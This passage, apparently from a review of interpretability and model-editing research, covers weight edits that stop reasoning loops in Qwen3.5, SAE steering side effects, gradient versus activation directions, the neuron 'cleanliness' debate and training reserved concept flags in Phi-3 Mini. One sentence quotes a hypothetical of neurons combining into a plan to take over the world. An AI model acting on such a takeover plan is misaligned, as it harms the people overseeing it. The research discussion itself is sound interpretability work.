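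Many networks have learned constants like this, called biases, but the linear layers of Qwen3.5 have none. Syed argues that this is why the gradient favours these channels. The training text requires the same shift everywhere, towards finishing sooner, and the easiest way to produce it is through a channel that is already constant.

To test the explanation, Syed trained only the four columns, which hold 4,096 weights, and calculated the vectors b₀, b₁ and b₂. Adding these vectors to the unedited model as it ran raised its score on 96 problems from 11.5 to 45.8 percent. The model with edited columns scored 42.7 percent. The weight edit is close to a steering vector stored in the weights, although the steered model finished 57 answers and the edited model finished 69.

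This test does not cover the other 510 of the 1,398 weights, which also matter. On their own, the 888 weights in the four columns let the model finish about 60 of 500 answers, and the other 510 let it finish about 65. Together they let it finish about 340. The push seems to work only above a threshold, so someone who tested each part separately would underestimate both.

The edit also changes the reasoning that comes before the end marker, rather than only making the marker more likely everywhere. In 94 percent of the answers that the edited model finished, the unedited model gave the marker a probability above one half at the same point. However, the unedited model rarely produces reasoning that leads to such a point.

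### Comparing and combining the edits

The gradient edit is concentrated in layers 0 to 2, while Astra's is in layers 15 and 19. The core of the gradient edit adds nearly the same vector to every token. Astra's edit depends on the input because it multiplies whatever the 64 neurons write along u. These neurons write 40 to 56 percent more along u on looping text than on text that finishes, so the edit makes a larger correction during a loop.

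The directions are also nearly perpendicular. The vectors that the gradient edit writes have an absolute cosine similarity with u of at most 0.05 for three of the four columns and 0.10 for the fourth. But this is weak evidence that the edits work differently, because unrelated directions in a 1,024-dimensional space are usually nearly perpendicular too. The edits' effects on the residual stream are more informative. On the same looping text, the gradient edit lowered the stream's cosine similarity with u at layer 15 only from 0.214 to 0.206, while Astra's edit lowered it to 0.065.

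The token budget determines which edit scores higher. Syed compared them under the MIT post's sampling settings, counting only finished answers. With 4,096 tokens, the 1,398-weight edit scored 39.5 percent and Astra's scored 6.7 percent. With 16,384 tokens, Astra's edit reached 27.5 percent. It scored higher than the other edit only with the full 32,768 tokens, at 52.1 percent against 45.7 percent.

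Syed then halved every change in the 139,750-weight gradient edit and added the edit to Astra's model. The combination scored 62.2 percent. Each score is the share of all answers that finish and are correct.

| Edit, at 32,768 tokens | Finished (%) | Correct among finished (%) | Score (%) | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra's edit | 67.8 | 76.8 | 52.1 | 21,966 |
| Gradient edit, 1,398 weights | 87.6 | 52.2 | 45.7 | 6,861 |
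| Astra's edit plus half-strength gradient edit | 91.8 | 67.8 | 62.2 | 11,523 |

Astra's edit allows long reasoning that often runs out of tokens, while the gradient edit ends reasoning early, often with a wrong answer. Adding the full-strength gradient edit to Astra's cut the median answer to 1,068 tokens, and the score was only 49.7 percent. Adding it at half strength kept much of the long reasoning, and most answers still finished. The half-strength gradient edit alone scored 46.7 percent, so the gain depended on both edits.

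Syed chose the strength from three values using MATH-500 itself, so 62.2 percent is the best of three results and was not checked on a separate test set. Quarter strength scored 59.8 percent, which suggests that the gain does not depend on a single setting. All of these results come from a preprint by a single independent researcher, who tested one small model and trained it only on mathematics problems.

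### Fixes are not copies

Each edit stops the loops without the other. This fits a chain of steps, where breaking any one step is enough, better than two copies of a looping feature, since duplicates usually make single edits fail. A loop probably also sustains itself, because each repetition gives the model more repeated text to continue, so many kinds of intervention could end it.

These results don't rule out duplicates, because neither edit simply deletes a signal. Astra's edit reverses a signal and makes it five times as strong, which could overpower a second copy, just as an edited fact can override an old one that is still there. The gradient edit may not remove anything. A better test would be to project u out of the stream completely and see whether the loops continue.

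The edits show that many parts of the model can control this behaviour. Besides the early, middle and last layers and the output, *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?* (Yao, 2026) proposes adjusting a time-step setting in Qwen3.5's linear attention. For other reasoning models, Yao edits only the output weights of the end marker, using a formula rather than a language model as the editor. The change is perpendicular to the average activations of normal reasoning, which protects them much as null-space methods protect known facts. We can't infer the number of copies from the number of working edits, just as we can't from the hundreds of steering vectors that make one model write code.

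A successful edit also doesn't prove that its author found the cause of the loops. The direction u is more active during loops, but this could be a consequence of looping or reflect something else that long answers have in common. In one of Kundu's runs, Claude considered projecting out the average difference between looping and finished answers, but decided against it because it judged that this difference also reflects ordinary reasoning and problem difficulty. The gradient edit stops most loops without acting on u, so the usual amount of activity along u is not enough to cause looping, although it may contribute.

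Astra received up to 50 rounds of feedback in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, and *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns that an edit that improves a benchmark may come from search rather than understanding. The evidence for u would be stronger if adding it to a model that normally finishes made the model loop, while adding random directions of the same size did not.

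The place where an edit works may also be specific to one trained network. In *WeightCode*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2026) had a language model write programs that calculate weight edits. Copying an edit into an independently trained network did not reproduce the gain, but rerunning the program on the new network's weights did.

### One deleted weight in OLMo-1B

A repair can fail to fix the cause of a problem even when the cause is known exactly. An experimenter damaged OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, by setting one weight in an early MLP output matrix to zero. On a sample of Wikipedia text, the model's perplexity rose from 17.4 to 2,884. Perplexity measures uncertainty about the next token, and a perplexity of 17.4 is like choosing among about 17 equally likely tokens. The damaged model completed "Tokyo is in" with "the ocean" and then repeated itself.

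The deleted weight controlled how strongly one neuron wrote to one coordinate of the residual stream. To repair the damage, the experimenter trained a correction to the whole row of weights that write to that coordinate, using the intact model's predictions as the target and keeping all other weights frozen. After 400 training steps on a laptop, perplexity had fallen to 25.2, and the correction had reversed about 93 percent of the increase in loss.

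The missing weight was part of the row, so training could have restored it, but training spread the repair over dozens of other weights instead. The correction had a cosine similarity of 0.13 with the original row and was nearly three times as long. Keeping only its 16 largest entries made the model much worse. The experimenter described the result as a new circuit, though it still writes to the same coordinate because the training setup allowed no other. Later layers may therefore receive much the same signal as before, from different neurons.

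Nothing in OLMo-1B compensated for the deleted weight, but other weights could replace it after a little training. An ablation detects only backups that already work, so it can make a weight look irreplaceable even when brief training would let other weights replace it. Fine-tuning could also restore a deleted feature through weights that the original edit did not change.

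## Turning single features up or down and measuring what else changes

Steering can change a feature's strength and be undone immediately, so it is a convenient way to find out what else the feature affects. In October 2024, Anthropic published a study that steered features linked to social bias. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) cites the study as evidence that a dictionary feature can change behaviour in ways that the texts activating it don't suggest. Also in 2024, O'Brien and colleagues strengthened a refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. According to *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026), this improved the intended safety behaviour but weakened unrelated abilities.

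Researchers usually discover such side effects by steering a feature on many inputs. Duan tested whether statistics about a feature that take little compute could predict the side effects before any steering.

### Measuring side effects

Duan took 300 dictionary features from each of four models: GPT-2 Small, Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.1 8B. To steer a feature, Duan added its direction d to the residual stream h at the last token of a short Wikipedia passage:

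h′ = h + αd, with α = 1

Some passages activated the feature strongly, some were chosen at random, and in others the feature was weak or inactive. Holding the feature at a fixed value would have lowered it where it was strong and raised it where it was weak or inactive. Adding the same amount in every passage shifts it in the same direction each time.

Duan measures a feature's stability by how consistently it changes the model's output. If Δᵢ is the change in the logits on passage i and Δ̄ is the average change, signed stability is the average of cos(Δᵢ, Δ̄) over all passages. Absolute stability is the same average, but ignores the sign of each cosine. Suppose steering changes the logits of two tokens by (1, 0) on two passages and by (−1, 0) on a third. The average change is (1/3, 0), so the cosines are 1, 1 and −1. Signed stability is 1/3, but absolute stability is 1. A feature can therefore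 get a perfect absolute score even if it sometimes pushes the output in the opposite direction from the average change.

The other measure, collateral spread, uses a second SAE one to four layers later. Duan counted how many of a fixed panel of that SAE's features changed by more than 0.05, averaged this count over passages, and divided it by the average size of the logit change. A steered feature that changes 12 later features and moves the logits by 4 units scores 3, while one that changes only 6 but moves the logits by 1 unit scores 6, because it changes more later features for the same effect on the output.

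The panel contains only features that are often active, so it can miss damage to rare ones, much as AlphaEdit's sample of facts can. It also doesn't distinguish changes the engineer wants from ones they don't. For example, steering a "dog" feature could raise a later "pet" feature, and that would count as collateral even if the engineer wanted it.

### Predicting them before steering

Some of the disturbance should be predictable from geometry. For a small push, a later feature j changes by about

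α(gⱼ · d)

where gⱼ is the gradient of that feature's strength, which describes how quickly it changes as the stream moves in each direction. If gⱼ · d is 0.1, steering with α = 1 changes the feature by 0.1, which is above Duan's threshold. With α = 0.4 it changes by 0.04, which is below it. A direction that overlaps with many of these gradients will disturb many features.

Duan estimated this overlap indirectly, using statistics that require no steering. These include the lengths of the feature's encoder and decoder vectors, how often the feature is active, and which other features tend to be active with it. Crowding measures how similar the feature's direction is to those of its nearest neighbours in the dictionary. The direct-logit footprint measures how much the direction would change the logits if it went straight to the output.

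A linear model combined these statistics, except how strongly the feature is normally active. On features not used to fit it, its predictions of signed stability had rank correlations with the measured values ranging from 0.40 (Gemma) to 0.59 (Pythia). For the number of later features disturbed, the correlations ranged from 0.38 (Gemma) to 0.63 (Llama). Averaged over eight such targets, the correlations were 0.19 to 0.45 higher than those for predictions based on how often a feature is active. In Gemma, though, the linear model could barely predict absolute stability (correlation 0.03).

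After fitting the linear model on some features, Duan used its predictions to rank the others, then steered the 25 to 32 with the best predicted scores and as many with the worst on new passages. The table gives the average absolute stability and collateral spread of each group.

| Model | Stability, best predicted | Stability, worst predicted | Collateral, best predicted | Collateral, worst predicted |
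|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.610 | 0.538 | 3.49 | 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 | 0.803 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.174 | 0.214 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.21 | 0.28 |

The choice improved both measures only in GPT-2, and the evidence for lower collateral there was weaker because the difference was not significant after the strictest correction for multiple comparisons. The advantage also shrank when Duan doubled the steering strength. In Pythia, only the difference in stability was statistically reliable, and in Gemma and Llama, only the difference in collateral was. Collateral fell by about 4 percent in Gemma and about 26 percent in Llama, and the reduction in Llama did not come from a weaker effect on the output.

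Even the best features in Llama had an average cosine of only 0.22, an angle of about 77 degrees, so steering the same feature changed the output in quite different directions from one passage to the next. An engineer can use the ranking to avoid some of the more disruptive features, but the remaining ones may still be unsafe to steer.

### Why the best predictor differs between models

Crowding was the best single predictor of collateral in GPT-2, with a rank correlation of 0.47. In Pythia and Llama, the best predictor was the direct-logit footprint, with rank correlations of 0.39 and 0.46. In Gemma, the strongest relationship was between signed stability and the length of the encoder vector.

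The dictionaries also differ. GPT-2's and Pythia's are the most crowded. Gemma's is much less crowded, but many more of its features are active at the same time. In Llama's, the decoder vectors vary in length. Duan always added one whole vector, so longer vectors meant stronger steering, and vector length had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the size of the intervention. Duan compared only four combinations of model and SAE, with different kinds of SAE, so these differences are possible but untested explanations.

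One controlled comparison suggests that the results depend on the dictionary as well as the model. Duan used the same layers of Llama but replaced dictionaries of about 32,000 features with ones of about 128,000. The statistics still predicted side effects better than the simple baselines. But choosing features by their predicted scores now improved stability rather than collateral, and only when the predictions used the direct-logit footprint. An engineer who changes dictionaries would therefore have to repeat the calibration, even for the same model.

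Geometry also leaves out how often features occur together. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, define the effective interference between two dictionary features as

I = ρπM

where ρ is the dot product of their directions (each of length one), π is the share of inputs on which both are active, and M is the average product of their strengths on those inputs. Two features with ρ = 0.5 have no effective interference if they never occur together. A pair with ρ = 0.1 that occurs together on 20 percent of inputs, with M = 4, has an interference of 0.08. So does a pair with the same overlap that occurs together on 1 percent of inputs with M = 80, although that pair's rare interactions are much stronger.

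Training can leave large overlaps in place when features don't occur together. Take a simple SAE that reads and writes each feature along the same unit vector, without offsets. If features a and b are both active, the activation is

x = zₐdₐ + z_b d_b

and the SAE reads feature a as dₐ · x = zₐ + ρz_b. This is the correct strength only if ρ = 0, so training pushes the two directions towards a right angle. If a and b are never active together, the error ρz_b never occurs, and training has no reason to remove the overlap. Costa and Tolooshams show that SAEs of this restricted kind reduce overlap selectively, among features that are active together. SAEs with offsets or separate encoder and decoder vectors have other ways to correct the error, so they can keep more of the overlap.

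Their analysis is about how SAEs reconstruct activations, but the same arithmetic may explain why steering can cause problems in a model whose features normally coexist well. An engineer may add feature a to a text where it would never occur naturally. If features a and b overlap by ρ = 0.5, adding 4 units of a raises the readout along b's direction by 2. The overlap was harmless on ordinary text, so statistics collected there would show little sign of the problem.

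### What activates a feature and what it changes

Researchers usually label a dictionary feature based on the texts that activate it most. This label describes what the feature's encoder vector responds to, rather than what its decoder direction adds to the residual stream. A label such as "mentions of refrigerators" therefore doesn't describe what the model will do if someone turns the feature up.

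Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, examined each feature's encoder vector and decoder direction using only the weights. They compared the encoder vector with every token's embedding (the vector that represents the token when it enters the model) to see which input tokens would activate the feature. They compared the decoder direction with the unembedding (the matrix that turns the final residual stream into logits) to see which output tokens the feature would promote. A feature passed their test if its ten highest-scoring tokens had similar spellings and embeddings and its scores were concentrated on a few tokens.

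In Llama 3.1 8B, many features in the earliest layers respond to particular input tokens, but hardly any promote particular output tokens. Features that respond to input tokens become rare after the first third of the model, and by the last layer, more than half of features promote particular output tokens. The exact shares depend on thresholds that Liu and Deng chose, but the trend stayed much the same when they changed them. The two Gemma models they tested don't show this division. Gemma uses the same matrix for input and output tokens, and the encoder and decoder vectors of its SAEs point in similar directions.

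To check the effects predicted from the weights, Liu and Deng took 100 features that promote particular tokens from each of several layers and set each to zero on the prompt that activated it most. This changed the logit of the token the feature was supposed to promote by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the model and layer. For comparison features of the same size, active at the same position, the median was 0.02 to 0.13. The weights therefore predict an effect on the output, at least where the feature is strongest, but the test doesn't measure what else changed.

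Many features have no recognisable token on either the input or the output side. Some may instead affect attention, by changing which tokens a later head attends to or how much attention a token receives. Lists of activating texts and promoted words would not describe that role.

### Features with no single effect

Hoang and colleagues studied how a feature's effect varies between prompts. They removed one active feature at a time after layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and recorded the change in the logits. They compared the SAE's reconstruction with and without the feature, since comparing with the original activation would have mixed the feature's effect with the SAE's reconstruction error.

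They distinguish two roles for features, borrowing terms from programming. A value-like feature carries much the same information wherever it appears, such as which country Paris is in. A pointer-like feature supports an operation whose result depends on the prompt. In one of their tests, the prompt contains a string of random words and later repeats the beginning of the string. The model has to continue with the word that came next the first time, so a feature that helps with copying may promote "enlarged" in one prompt and an unrelated word in another.

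In all three kinds of SAE that Hoang and colleagues tested, few features had a consistent effect along one direction in the logits. Value-like features more often had effects confined to a few dimensions, though usually more than one. The effects of pointer-like features were mostly scattered. The two groups are not entirely comparable, because the researchers selected them differently. They found value-like features by searching for sets that could change a city's country in the model's answer, which gave thousands of features in each SAE. They selected pointer-like features for being active across examples of tasks such as copying and rule-following, which gave between 4 and 78 per task.

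This makes Duan's stability score harder to interpret. A feature that always helps with copying would score badly because it promotes different words in different prompts. Low stability is a reason not to use a feature to push the model towards a particular output, but it isn't proof that the feature does several unrelated things. To judge an edit to a copying feature, an engineer would have to measure how well the model copies rather than which words become more likely.

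### Different directions for detecting and changing a feature

The best direction for detecting a feature may be a poor direction for changing it. Suppose activations have two coordinates, and switching a sentence from "he" to "she" changes them by (3, 1), but later layers use only the second coordinate, adding twice its value to the logit of "she". A detector benefits from the first coordinate, where the difference is larger. But moving the activation one unit along (3, 1) raises the logit by only 0.63, because most of that movement is in the first coordinate, which later layers ignore. Moving it one unit along the logit's gradient, (0, 2), raises the logit by 2.

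*Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2026) compared activations and gradients on 10 models and 15 tasks, including gender, emotion, language and facts about countries. Each example had two possible words for the same context, such as "she" and "he". Drechsel and Herbold extracted one of three signals from these examples: the activations with each word filled in, the gradients of the loss with respect to the activations, or the gradients of the loss with respect to the weights.

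One way they turned a signal into a direction was to average the differences between the two words:

d = (1/N) Σᵢ oᵢ(Fᵢ − Aᵢ)

Here Fᵢ is the signal for the original word in example i, Aᵢ is the signal for the alternative, and oᵢ is 1 or −1, chosen so that all the differences point the same way. They also trained a small network that compresses each signal to a single number and predicts the difference from it. Using each of three signals in these two ways gave six methods, which they compared with features from existing SAEs.

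The intervention score measures how much the probability of the target word changes. If strengthening the feature raises that probability by 0.2 and weakening the feature lowers it by 0.1, the score is the average, 0.15. To limit side effects, each method had to keep 1/(1 + loss) on general text at or above 99 percent of its original value. If the loss starts at 3, it can rise by only about 0.04. However, an average loss can hide serious damage to rare abilities.

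Averaged activations were best for detecting features, and averaged weight gradients were best for changing them. Gradients also had an advantage without weight edits, as averaged activation gradients had about twice the effect of averaged activations when added to the stream like an ordinary steering vector. This advantage largely disappeared when Drechsel and Herbold used all layers together instead of selecting the best layer for each feature. The trained network generally detected features less well than a simple average and did not consistently change them more.

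SAE features had the smallest average effect of all the methods (0.050), and for the emotion task, the researchers could not find a suitable feature in some of the SAEs. This supports the earlier advice to use labelled examples when the concept is already known. The same examples can also give one direction for monitoring a feature and another for steering it.

Timing accounts for some of the gradients' advantage. Activations for "he" and "she" are identical until the word itself appears, so the activation methods have to learn from a later point than the one where steering must act. Gradient methods can compare two possible next words before either appears. To check how much timing matters, Drechsel and Herbold selected SAE features using activations from before the word. The average effect rose from 0.050 to 0.075, still far below that of the gradient methods. This check covers only SAE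 features, so it doesn't show how much timing affects averaged activation differences.

They measured effects on one specified word, not on longer answers. A direction that makes "she" more likely could leave the next sentence unaffected or change much more than the pronoun. They also combined a detector based on activations with a change based on weight gradients. This generally did better than trained networks that used one signal, but not consistently better than the simple averages.

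### How much a neuron's main job tells an engineer

Individual neurons would be easier to edit if each had one clear purpose. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published on 15 October 2026 by Nick Cammarata of the AI startup Goodfire, argues that most of them do. Cammarata did a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, in which he counted the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activity as separate "poles". He estimated that about 90 percent of poles have one main job. Another 7 percent or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained.

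Cammarata attributes much of the apparent mixing to a neuron extending its role step by step. One neuron began by detecting "iy", then also detected "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that he now describes a famous image-model neuron, active for both cats and cars, as a detector of pointy objects, because it also responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face.

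In 2023, when Cammarata worked at OpenAI, his project could interpret only 1.7 percent of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, objects that the rise from 1.7 to 90 percent is not a like-for-like comparison. According to the essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, the earlier figure counts the 5,203 neurons for which a short explanation written by GPT-4 accounted for more than half of the variance in the neuron's activity. That is a much stricter requirement than having one main job. The "iy" neuron could fail it, because a short explanation that mentions only "iy" doesn't cover the neuron's activity on "do it yourself".

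The model is also different. When Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools, he estimated that about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning. Sampling error is only about 4 percentage points either way, so it can't explain the difference from 1.7 percent. Better tools and a looser definition could each explain some of it, but we can't tell from these figures how much each contributed.

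Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, also thinks the definition is too loose. *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (IBTimes UK, 2026) quotes him calling the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Several of the essay's examples still look to him like neurons with mixed meanings. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and a companion paper with the technical details has not yet appeared.

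The looser definition is a practical problem for editing because the side roles it allows could become side effects. Turning down the "iy" neuron could also affect how the model handles "do it yourself". Astra's edit to the smaller Qwen model involved 128 neurons. If 10 percent of poles have something other than one main job, an edit to 128 poles would include about 13 of these on average. Like the label on a dictionary feature, a description of what activates a neuron does not describe its effects.

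Even single-purpose neurons would still interfere with one another, because all of GPT-2 XL's neurons write into a residual stream of only 1,600 dimensions.

Nanda's other objection is that understanding part of what a neuron does doesn't mean understanding all of it. In his example, a neuron for pointed objects could become part of a plan to take over the world when a neuron for socks is also active. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion possible pairs of neurons, and larger groups add many more combinations. Researchers can't examine them all, and a test that increases the activation of one neuron at a time would miss a function that depends on two being active together.

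## Reserving sixteen dimensions for five chosen concepts

Steering and weight edits rely on features a model has already learned. An engineer who can train the model further could instead teach it to keep a feature in a chosen place. Ye and Cui (2026), in *Efficient Representations are Controllable Representations*, did this for five concepts and reported that the model began to lose its own copies of them. If training does remove these duplicates, editing the feature in its chosen place would leave no other copy in the model.

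### How the flags work

Ye and Cui used Phi-3 Mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters and a residual stream of 3,072 dimensions. They reserved 16 of these dimensions for dogs, cats, animals, food and programming, with one to four neighbouring dimensions per concept. Each group serves as a flag that should have a fixed positive value when the model's reply needs knowledge of the concept, and zero otherwise. The flags had to be correct after both attention and the MLP in each of the 32 layers.

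The training data was about 100 million tokens in 50,000 texts, all written by other language models. Ye and Cui assigned each text a random subset of the five concepts, and a model then had to write text that required knowledge of them. The text did not have to name the concepts, so a reply about the world's most popular pet could count as a dog text without containing the word "dog".

In the first stage of training, which lasted about 5,000 steps, the researchers wrote the correct flag values into the reserved dimensions at every layer while the model learned to predict the text. In the second stage, they stopped supplying the values and penalised wrong flags with a position loss:

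L_position = (1/K) Σₖ (1/16) Σ_d (h_{k,d} − ĥ_{k,d})²

Here K is the number of layers, h_{k,d} is the model's value in reserved dimension d at layer k, and ĥ_{k,d} is the target. If a flag has two dimensions, each with a target of 3, and the model's values are 2 and 3, the squared errors are 1 and 0. Ye and Cui added this loss to the ordinary next-token loss and increased its weight during training. They applied it only to the model's replies and let all the model's parameters change.

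After training, the flags were reliable from layer 5 onwards. They were less reliable in earlier layers, probably because those layers did not yet represent what the text was about. The flags also turned on while the model processed the user's message, although the position loss had never covered that part of the text.

### Overwriting the flags

Ye and Cui steered the trained model by replacing the flags with values they chose at every layer as it generated text. The table summarises their published examples for two prompts, except one that produced another reply about dogs.

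| Prompt | Forced on | Forced off | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell me a funny story | – | – | An inventor plans a device that translates birds' language |
| Tell me a funny story | animals, dogs | – | A dog named Rover hides the dog toys |
| Tell me a funny story | animals | dogs | An owl tells a tale about a squirrel |
| Tell me a funny story | programming, animals, dogs | – | A dog named Barkley writes a program to automate his walks |
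| What's your favorite animal? | – | – | Dogs |
| What's your favorite animal? | food | animals | Cooking |
| What's your favorite animal? | programming | animals | Recursion |

Switching a flag on clearly changed the topic, even when nothing in the prompt suggested it. The evidence for switching a concept off is weaker. The owl story is little evidence that switching off the dog flag worked, because the unsteered story had no dog in it either. In the two replies that don't name an animal, the researchers had also forced another topic on, which could have kept animals out by itself. A cleaner test would ask for a story about a dog, force the dog flag off, and leave the other flags alone.

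Ye and Cui give examples rather than success rates, so it is unclear how often the steering fails. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, measured a related method more thoroughly. They trained models to predict text using a list of the upcoming passage's features, supplied through a separate encoder. They steer the model by changing the list. For 100 concepts, another language model scored how strongly the intended concept appeared in the replies, from 0 to 2. Their model with 412 million parameters averaged 1.51. A control model of similar size, trained on the same data without the encoder, averaged 0.93 when they fine-tuned it separately for each concept and 0.76 when they used prompts. The control's replies were slightly more fluent in both cases.

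Even a high success rate would not show that Phi-3 Mini has only one copy of a concept, because a strongly forced flag could override any other copies.

### The test for leftover copies

To look for other copies, Ye and Cui averaged the layer 10 activations over each reply and trained linear probes to detect the concepts. The probes could use all 3,072 dimensions in the original model, but only the 3,056 dimensions outside the flags in the trained model. The table shows the probes' accuracy in percent.

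| Concept | Change in points | Original model | Trained model, flags excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | −18.1 | 77.8 | 59.7 |
| Dogs | −10.3 | 70.2 | 59.9 |
| Animals | −9.8 | 82.0 | 72.2 |
| Food | −9.4 | 84.0 | 74.6 |
| Programming | −4.3 | 97.5 | 93.2 |
| Finance (no flag) | −1.6 | 87.0 | 85.4 |
| Average without finance | −10.4 | 82.3 | 71.9 |

Ye and Cui conclude that the model has begun to erode its earlier representations but retains some of the information, and it may retain a good deal. If half the test texts contained each concept, guessing would score 50 percent, and the average probe fell from 32 points above guessing to 22. By that measure, about two thirds of the readable signal remained outside the flags on average, and about nine tenths remained for programming.

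The comparison also mixes the effect of the flags with the effect of further training, because the baseline is the model before this training rather than a model trained on the same 100 million tokens without flags. Finance is meant to separate the two effects, but the researchers did not assign it to the texts as they did the other concepts. Training on thousands of texts that combine dogs, food and programming at random could change how the model represents those topics while hardly affecting finance. A sixth concept, assigned to texts in the same way but given no flag, would be a better control. With one trained model and one control concept, it is also hard to tell how much these figures would vary by chance.

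### Was scarce space the reason?

Ye and Cui attribute the erosion to efficiency. Once a flag reliably supplies a concept, a second copy takes up room the model could use for something else, so training gradually removes it. They also write that nothing in the training procedure required the model to use the flags.

They estimated the price of space by reserving more of it and measuring perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

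| Reserved dimensions | Share of the stream (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 11.04 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 11.16 |
| 64 | 2.1 | 12.04 |
| 128 | 4.2 | 12.22 |

Reserving sixteen dimensions therefore raises perplexity only a little, and larger reservations raise it more. The first 16 dimensions added about 0.0075 each, the next 48 added 0.018 each, and the last 64 added only 0.003 each. If lost room were the only cause, later dimensions should add at least as much as earlier ones, because a model short of room would lose its least useful features first. Fine-tuning on synthetic text can itself change perplexity on Wikipedia, and measuring that effect would require a model trained without flags. It is also unclear whether the larger reservations held more concepts or only more dimensions for the same ones.

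The possible gain is small too. A copy of a yes-or-no concept needs one direction, so dropping five copies frees at most about five dimensions. If each affects perplexity as much as the first 16 did on average, freeing five would improve perplexity by about 0.04 points. Gains this small can influence training over many steps, but other pressures could easily be as strong.

One such pressure comes from the first stage of training. The correct flags described the whole text, including the part that the model still had to predict, so a model that ignored them would predict worse. Castillo and colleagues prove how much worse. Let C be the text so far, Y the next L tokens, and F a signal about them. A model that ignores F cannot get its average loss per token below H(Y | C)/L, where H is the uncertainty that remains about Y. A model that uses F can get down to H(Y | C, F)/L. The difference between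 the two is

I(Y; F | C)/L

which is the information F provides about the coming text beyond what the earlier text already provides.

Suppose a prompt leaves an even chance that the next 100 tokens will be about dogs, and the flag indicates whether they will be. Using the flag then lowers the loss by ln 2 ≈ 0.69 in total, or about 0.007 per token. If the prompt already makes dogs 99 percent likely, the reduction is only about 0.0006 per token. By the estimate above, freeing five dimensions would lower the loss by about 0.003 per token. The example is invented, but it suggests that the first stage could reward use of the flags at least as strongly as scarce space does. Since Ye and Cui assigned the concepts at random, prompts probably often left some doubt about which ones the reply would need.

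In the second stage, the model now has to write the flags itself. It calculates them only from the text so far, so they contain no new information about what comes next. Castillo and colleagues make the same point about their own models, which also predict their own signals when nobody is steering them. The signals no longer lower the loss, but the dependence learned in training remains. Ye and Cui describe their two stages similarly, as "first build dependence, then transfer responsibility." Skipping the first stage and training with the position loss from the start could test whether efficiency alone makes a model depend on its flags.

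Castillo and colleagues also have some evidence that the information in the signal matters. In one comparison, they spliced together pieces of different training documents, which made the text harder to predict from the preceding text and made the signal more useful. Steering at the highest strength became 12.2 percent more effective.

Dependence on the flags does not by itself explain why other copies would fade. Scarcity could be one reason, and another could be that the flags are easier to read. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained image classifiers on pictures in which shape and colour both revealed the right answer. In one network, colour was almost perfectly readable after training, while shape was less readable in some layers than before training. The network favoured the feature that was easier to read from its untrained state. A flag with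 a fixed position and nearly fixed value is about as easy to read as a feature can be, so training might favour it and let the unused alternatives fade.

The parallel is loose, because shape and colour are different properties rather than two copies of one, and Hermann and Lampinen did not vary the width of the layers. Varying the width of a language model would help decide between the explanations. Copies should last longer in a wider model with spare room if scarcity causes the erosion, but width should make little difference if disuse causes it.

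### Losses that control sharing or copying directly

Chang, Deng and Chen (2025), in *SAFR*, tried to control how much room information gets, rather than where it goes. They apply the idea of capacity to the tokens of a text instead of to features. For a token with activation vector hᵢ, they add up the squared overlaps with the other tokens' vectors and call the sum Pᵢ. If all the vectors have length one, the token's capacity is 1/(1 + Pᵢ), so less overlap means more capacity. Their training loss is

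L = L_task + λ₁ Σᵢ √(Pᵢ/E) + λ₂ Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ(1 − Iᵢⱼ)/T²

where E is the number of dimensions, T is the text length, Aᵢⱼ is the attention from token i to token j, and Iᵢⱼ is a measure of their overlap. The first added term discourages overlap for tokens that a learned word mask lets through as important. The second encourages overlap between tokens that attend to each other. Neither term contains capacity itself, which the researchers measured afterwards.

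The experiments used a one-layer transformer that classifies movie reviews as positive or negative. On one dataset, important tokens had an average capacity of 0.41, compared with 0.10 for the rest. Deleting the 30 percent of words with the highest capacity lowered accuracy from 73.0 to 54.7 percent, whereas in an ordinary model the same procedure raised it from 71.8 to 75.0 percent. With the word mask but neither added term, accuracy fell from 71.2 to 62.0 percent, so the mask alone accounts for about half of the drop. Setting both λ₁ and λ₂ to 100 lowered accuracy on the full reviews to 61.5 percent.

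SAFR shows that a training loss can influence how a small model divides its capacity. It does not address duplicates, because a token can have plenty of capacity in one layer while another layer holds the same information.

A loss can also penalise copies directly. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a Guide Labs model that splits the activations just before the output into a part for labelled concepts, a part for everything else, and a remainder. Training starts with the correct concept labels and then relies increasingly on the model's own predictions, much like Ye and Cui's two stages. The loss also penalises covariance between the first two parts, which discourages the second from repeating the first.

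This penalty covers only linear relationships and adjusts only the small network that computes the second part, so the transformer layers before that network may still contain several copies of a concept. Madsen and colleagues also warn of concept leakage, where a concept's value carries information beyond its label. Ye and Cui's flags could have the same problem. If a flag's target is 3, a value of 3.1 adds almost nothing to the position loss, but the difference could carry unrelated information to later layers. Overwriting the flag would erase that information too.

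### Showing that a flag is the only copy in use

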